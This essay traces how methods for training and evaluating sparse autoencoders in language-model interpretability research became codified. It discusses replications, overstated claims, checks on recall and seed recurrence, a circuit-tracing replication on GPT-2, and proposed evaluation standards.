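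A latent that recurs still needs other evidence for its meaning, as Lamsiyah and colleagues argue. For example, Nanda's rare latents shared a direction across two seeds, probably because of how training works. But recurrence is easy to check for a latent that matters. A latent that recurs in 95% of runs has an 86% chance of appearing in all of the next three runs, compared with about 1 in 8,000 for one that recurs in 5%.

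## Which parts were codified and which claims went too far

In the early 1970s several British laboratories tried to build the TEA laser, a gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had recently announced. Harry Collins, a sociologist of science, interviewed the scientists and reported in *The TEA Set* (1974) that none of them had succeeded from published papers alone. Every laboratory with a working laser had been in personal contact with people who already had one. Collins later gave the example of an electrical lead that had to be short. Early builders did not know that the lead's length mattered, so they had no reason to record it.

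Collins called such knowledge tacit, meaning that people pass it on through practice and contact, often without noticing. Codified knowledge is written down fully enough for a stranger to use.

Bloom left a detail of the same kind, the passage length of 128 tokens, out of his list of training settings. But he also published his training code, which had to contain the length, so a stranger who ran the code would have used the right value without knowing that it mattered. It is reasonable to infer from this that a method is codified if strangers can repeat a result from text and code, but the inference covers only the result they repeat, and only if they really were strangers.

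### Strangers, advisers and library calls

By 2026, training an SAE met both conditions. Korznikov and colleagues were not in any of the groups that built the main tools, and they credited no adviser in their acknowledgements. They trained their SAEs with Marks's public library, which took about 12 hours per SAE on one GPU, and tested them with SAEBench. They also altered the training by freezing parts of the network. Altering a procedure usually takes more understanding than running it, so this is better evidence of codification than repeating a published run would be.

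The replications of 2023 are weaker evidence. They show that the method could spread between groups, but not that text and code were enough, because the replicators had help from people who already knew the method. Sharkey answered Cunningham and Riggs's questions, Anthropic's researchers advised Nanda, and Nanda then mentored Bloom in a training programme. People also moved between groups. Hoagy Cunningham, who co-led the 2023 replication of Conjecture's work, was a co-author of *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024), which extended Anthropic's method to the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. Collins found that there had been contact of this kind in every case he studied where a laser worked.

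People who reuse code can also adopt a wrong explanation of why it works. Bloom at first credited ghost gradients, which a bug had disabled, with keeping his latents alive. Anyone who reran his code would have got good dictionaries and had no reason to doubt the explanation.

Judging a dictionary's quality was harder to codify. Bricken and colleagues looked for a single metric and did not find a satisfactory one. They tried measuring the total information in the autoencoder and its data, but this did not generally track how interpretable the latents seemed. Instead, they read latents, checked how often latents fired, measured reconstruction error and experimented with toy models. Reading latents took practice, because some made no sense at first and became clear only after closer study.

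In July 2024 Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar difficulty with one of its older results, which did not involve SAEs. The result was a set of tables of the three-token combinations that a small model had learned to associate. The team found it "quite fiddly to reproduce" because it depended on subtle details of how they trained the model. The first paper lacked some details, which even its authors' colleagues had to rediscover. In the best runs, about 25% to 75% of the entries were interpretable. The team warned that if fewer than about 10% are, a researcher may be interpreting patterns that are not real.

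Building a strong baseline also takes skill. Lamsiyah and colleagues reanalyse a study that amplified a group of SAE latents in Gemma 2 to make the model better at judging whether film reviews were positive. The study used four prompts, and the table gives F1 scores out of 100.

| Prompt | Without the edit | With the edit | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 45.3 | 82.5 | 37.2 |
| Second | 68.5 | 83.5 | 15.0 |
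| Third | 80.3 | 86.6 | 6.3 |
| Fourth | 86.4 | 89.4 | 3.0 |

The unedited model with the best prompt beat the edited model with either of the two worst prompts. Someone who tested only the first prompt would have reported a 37-point gain, and anyone who reran the code would have got the same result.

### What the papers claimed

The papers behind the early excitement stated many of their own limits.

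| | Main claim | Limits the authors stated |
|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues (2023) | An unsupervised method that scales can resolve superposition in language models | The SAEs lost information and worked less well on MLP layers |
| Bricken and colleagues (2023) | An SAE can extract latents "significantly more monosemantic than neurons" | One-layer model; hand-picked examples; no satisfactory measure of success |
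| Templeton and colleagues (2024) | "High-quality features" exist in a production model, some of them relevant to safety | "Very preliminary" research; hand-picked examples; no gold-standard measure of quality |

Bricken and colleagues took "an agnostic position" on whether models are really composed of features, though they thought the agreement between their two models suggested that models are. They said the question they were "least able to answer" was how much of the layer their latents explain. Templeton and colleagues listed latents related to deception, power-seeking and bioweapons. A model can represent lying because its training data includes text about lies, and they warned readers "not to read too much into the mere existence of such features".

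Some of the wording went further than the evidence. Templeton and colleagues use "features" for the meaningful concepts that a model supposedly represents, and a few paragraphs later for the hidden units of their SAE. A reader can easily assume that the units are the concepts, which is what the study had to establish. Bricken and colleagues also slightly overstated the significance of the agreement between their two models. Both models had learned from the same text, which alone could produce similar latents. Heap and colleagues later got high interpretability scores from untrained models.

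Others then strengthened the claims. Korznikov and colleagues cite *Towards Monosemanticity* for the idea that interpretable latents prove an SAE has captured a model's genuine features. Bricken and colleagues did not argue this in that paper. They noted that latents could in theory reflect structure in the training data alone, so they tested how the latents affected the model's output.

### What a rerun can check

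The claims fall into four groups, and running the published code again tests each of them to a different degree.

#### The latents are interpretable

The evidence was a set of closely studied examples, blind ratings by one author, and automated scores. A rerun on an open model can confirm that a new dictionary again contains latents with clear themes. It gives much weaker evidence that the descriptions of those latents are complete, because researchers usually start from text on which a latent is active and check whether the text fits the description. This measures precision (Anthropic calls it specificity) but not recall (sensitivity). If a corpus contains 1,000 passages about neuroscience and a latent is active on 100 of them and on no others, its precision is 100% and its recall is 10%.

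Two months after *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Anthropic's researchers checked recall, meaning how reliably the paper's featured latents activated on text about their concepts. They had a Claude model rate 160,000 short passages for relevance to four of these concepts. Passages about the Golden Gate Bridge were too rare to test. For the other three concepts (brain science, transit infrastructure and tourist attractions), the featured latents did not activate on most of the relevant passages. The brain-science latent did not activate anywhere in a passage on nerve regeneration that Claude had rated 10 out of 10. Other latents activated on some of the missed passages, but the researchers could not account for every clear case and concluded that they should be somewhat cautious in how they described features.

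Outsiders could not have made this check because Claude 3 Sonnet is proprietary. Templeton and colleagues did not disclose the model's size and left the units off some of their plots.

#### The dictionary is a faithful decomposition

Bricken and colleagues' main dictionary recovered 79% of the loss, and their largest recovered 94.5%. They urged strong caution about these numbers because they expected a long tail of rare features, with each further gain requiring more features than the last. A better test would replace the activations with those predicted from the latents' descriptions. They estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for 100,000 latents and a single passage of 4,096 tokens.

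A rerun gives the loss recovered again, but it cannot show whether the missing part matters. It also repeats any flaw in how the experiment edits latents. Suppose the activation is (5, 2), the SAE reconstructs it as (4, 2), and the researcher deletes a latent that contributes (0, 1). Inserting the edited reconstruction changes the activation to (4, 1), so half of the squared change comes from the SAE's error. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a fix, which is to add the error back:

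x′ = x + D(z′ − z)

Here z and z′ are the latents before and after the edit. In the example, this gives an activation of (5, 1), and an edit that changes nothing leaves it at (5, 2).

Even a clean edit can give the same result on every rerun and still support a wrong explanation of the model. Lamsiyah and colleagues give numbers for the counterexample described at the start, in which an edit changes the output through a route the model did not use. One input has the activation (2, 0, 1) and another has (0, 0, 0). The model's output is the sum of the second and third coordinates, so it is 1 for the first input and 0 for the second. A researcher takes the part of the first activation that lies along the direction (1, 1, 0) and copies it into the second, which becomes (1, 1, 0). The output changes from 0 to 1, as the researcher hoped. But the edit produced that 1 through the second coordinate,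 while the model normally gets it from the third.

#### There is one set of units

Bricken and colleagues offered the Arabic-script pair, the broader agreement between two models and a conjecture about an ideal set of features. They trained their two dictionaries on different transformers and different tokens, so a latent without a match could reflect a difference between the models, the data or the SAEs. Retraining an SAE on the same activations with a new seed removes the first two explanations, which makes it a direct test of whether a dictionary is the model's own list of features. Paulo and Belrose ran this test and found that fewer than half the latents recurred. That rate is low enough to rule out treating any single dictionary as the model's own list, although a high rate would not have settled the question.

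#### The latents are useful

In 2023, Bricken and colleagues made a conditional claim of practical use. They listed six things a decomposition would allow if people could interpret when its latents are active and what those latents do, and if the latents together explained a significant portion of the layer's function. The list included watching for a particular feature and changing a model's behaviour in predictable ways. The evidence consisted of demonstrations with selected latents. Rerunning the code can reproduce such demonstrations, but usefulness depends on whether an ordinary probe or a prompt works better, and the original code included neither.

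### Replicating a finding about a known mechanism

A replication can also test a finding instead of a procedure. *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, applied a new method to a part of GPT-2 Small that others had already explained. The method, circuit tracing, was introduced by Anthropic in 2025 and produces diagrams of how a model reaches an answer. It uses cross-layer transcoders, close relatives of SAEs. An SAE reconstructs an activation from itself, while a cross-layer transcoder reads the input to an MLP layer and uses a few active latents to predict the output of that layer and of every later MLP layer.

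The known mechanism completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17", where a sensible answer is a two-digit number above 11. Michael Hanna, Ollie Liu and Alexandre Variengien showed in 2023 that certain MLP neurons together raise the scores of later years and lower those of earlier ones.

Goodfire's team wrote its own code for building and pruning the diagrams, reusing only Anthropic's display tool. The team's transcoder had 589,824 latents, with accuracy and sparsity consistent with Anthropic's reports. This is good evidence that Anthropic's description was complete enough for others to follow.

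The finding itself replicated less cleanly. For each influential latent, the team measured how much it raises the score of each possible end year t after each start year y:

s(y, t) = a(y) × (d · uₜ)

Here a(y) is the latent's activation, d is the sum of its decoder directions, and uₜ is the vector that turns the model's final activation into a score for t. Several latents favoured large years, as expected. But the most influential one for the answer 18 mainly promoted years above 60, almost regardless of the start year, so it would promote 62 even when the start year was 1790. Another contributed only when the start year was 11. A third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task needs.

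Goodfire's researchers count the column-like pattern in their heatmaps as a similarity to the neurons. This is weak evidence, because only a(y) in the formula depends on the start year. Every row is therefore the same pattern multiplied by one number, so columns appear whatever the latent does, as they would for a single neuron. For the same reason, one latent is not enough to compare years. To favour years above 11 after 1711 and years above 90 after 1790, the model needs several latents that are active for different start years. Goodfire's heatmaps show latents one at a time. A fairer test would add up the influential latents and check whether the boundary moves with the start year.

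The team suggests that its results may be untidy because it selected latents with a single prompt, while Hanna and his co-authors had combined results from many. It also picked the clearest examples by hand and did not repeat the earlier interventions. It found some latents that nobody had been looking for, including one that promotes even years after odd ones and also responds just before the second half of pairs such as "pros and cons". A separate test would be needed to show whether GPT-2 treats odd and even as a kind of opposition.

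### Open tools and the people who used them

Once the tools were public, a sceptic could test a claim with little more than the resources needed to support it. Kantamneni and colleagues ran their probes on SAEs that Google DeepMind had released. Korznikov and colleagues used a public library, public models and a public benchmark, and report no funding beyond their institutions. In 2023 a critic would first have had to train an SAE, and supporters could have blamed a bad result on poor training, an objection that is much weaker when the SAE comes from supporters.

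Many of the critics had in fact been supporters, or at least builders.

| Researcher | Earlier contribution | Critical work as author or co-author |
|---|---|---|
| Sharkey | Conjecture's 2022 test with planted features | Leask and colleagues |
| Nanda | Open replication of 2023 | Leask and colleagues; Kantamneni and colleagues; Smith and colleagues |
| Bloom | Dictionaries for GPT-2 Small; SAELens | Leask and colleagues |
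| Bussmann | BatchTopK SAE | Leask and colleagues |
| Rajamanoharan | JumpReLU SAE | Kantamneni and colleagues; Smith and colleagues |
| Chanin | SAELens | Audit of SAEBench |

This overlap makes some criticisms of the negative results less plausible, because these researchers knew how to train a good SAE and had reasons to want SAEs to work. But it also means the negative results are not fully independent of one another, since Nanda alone co-wrote three of them. The controls by Heap and colleagues and by Korznikov and colleagues are valuable partly because they came from outside this group. Even so, Korznikov and colleagues used the group's software, so a bug in the shared library or benchmark could affect both sides of the argument.

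### Why the correction took more than a year

More than a year passed between the papers of autumn 2023 and the first widely discussed negative results. One explanation for the delay is that researchers overclaimed, though this describes how the papers were received better than what they said. The papers included most of the caveats that critics later raised, but people repeated the titles and vocabulary more than the caveats, as Sharkey had already found with his estimate of the number of features.

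Nobody could settle whether SAE latents were a model's own units, because there was no list of true features to check them against. Researchers could have tested practical uses sooner without such a list. Labelled data already provided the right answers for classification, so anyone could have compared an SAE with a linear probe as soon as SAEs were available.

The normal pace of research may explain part of the delay in testing these claims. Gemma Scope appeared in August 2024 and Kantamneni and Engels posted their first results in November, so people tested dictionaries for a capable model within three months of getting them. But other tests needed no new tools. Nanda trained a second SAE with a different seed in 2023 but did not report how many ordinary latents recurred. Bricken and colleagues' appendix included a control in which a model with shuffled weights got the better automated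 score, yet researchers kept relying on that score. Korznikov and colleagues also point out that papers on dictionary learning theory from 2012 to 2015 gave reason to expect good reconstruction without recovery of the true features.

The best explanation for these missed tests is that the field had scores that were easy to improve. Templeton and colleagues found that a low training loss tended to go with interpretable latents. They called it an imperfect measure, but it let them treat dictionary learning as "a standard machine learning problem" and work out how best to allocate compute. Researchers could likewise show within days that a new SAE design improved reconstruction and sparsity, while testing whether latents recur or beat a probe offered no such steady progress. Google DeepMind's team later called its own reliance on these two measures a tactical error. Researchers needed such proxies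 at first because they had no ground truth, but they did not have to keep optimising them once better tests were practical.

### Writing down how to evaluate

Training became routine when people turned advice into defaults. Two works from 2026 try to do something similar for evaluation. Lamsiyah and colleagues set out what counts as weak, moderate and stronger evidence for four kinds of claim:

| Claim | Weak | Moderate | Stronger |
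|---|---|---|---|
| A description fits a latent | A label based on selected examples that activate it | It predicts activation on new examples, both positive and negative | It also holds up on misleading near-misses and separates the latent from similar ones |
| Latents predict or diagnose something | A correlation in the training data | Good results on held-out data, compared with a relevant baseline | Tests of generalisation and calibration, equal supervision, and checks for confounding or leaked data |
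| A latent has a role in a mechanism | Latents are active together, or behaviour changes without proper controls | A targeted edit has the predicted effect | Tests that change the meaning of the input, control for reconstruction error and examine other pathways |
| Latents can control behaviour | A few selected successes | A gain over a baseline, with effects on other abilities measured | Equal effort in selecting and tuning the baselines, plus tests of robustness, side effects and persistence |

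Each rating applies to a claim rather than a whole paper, so one paper can have several. Bricken and colleagues compared their Arabic latent with a separate measure of Arabic script over 40 million tokens of Arabic and non-Arabic text, and found a correlation of 0.74. This is at least moderate evidence for their description of the latent. Templeton and colleagues have weaker evidence for their descriptions of the four latents they featured, because Claude rated only text that activated them. Goodfire's study offers fairly weak evidence about mechanism, since the team did not edit any latents.

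Researchers seem to seldom attempt the hardest kind of claim, about how one part of a computation depends on another. At most 14 of the survey's 138 studies trace such a dependence, while far more describe latents or edit them. These counts are only a rough guide because they reflect what Lamsiyah and colleagues chose to extract from each study.

The protocol that Korznikov and colleagues recommend, with its three partly random controls, is closer to a procedure. It specifies how to initialize each control. The one with a frozen decoder starts from random directions that follow the covariance of real activations, and the other two start from uniformly random directions. Researchers then compare the new SAE with all three controls on whichever scores they use to argue for the new design, and they interpret each gap separately instead of giving a single pass or fail verdict.

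At 12 hours per SAE, one seed takes 48 GPU hours and three seeds take six GPU days, which is feasible for most research groups. A library could run nearly all of this automatically.

The protocol sets no minimum gap between a new SAE and the controls, and does not specify which control the SAE has to beat. For each near-tie in their abstract, Korznikov and colleagues used whichever control scored highest, and a sceptical reviewer could do the same to any new design. Identical settings may also favour the new SAE if its developers tuned them for it, because a control with a frozen decoder might do better with a different learning rate.

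The controls do not replace ordinary baselines. An SAE can beat all three controls and still lose to a linear probe, and one that fails against them may still have some practical use. The survey's table covers comparisons with ordinary baselines, but its stronger levels depend on terms such as "relevant" and "matched" that a researcher has to interpret for each task. For example, the attention-pooled probe that removed much of the SAEs' advantage over last-token baselines was a relevant baseline that researchers first had to think of building.
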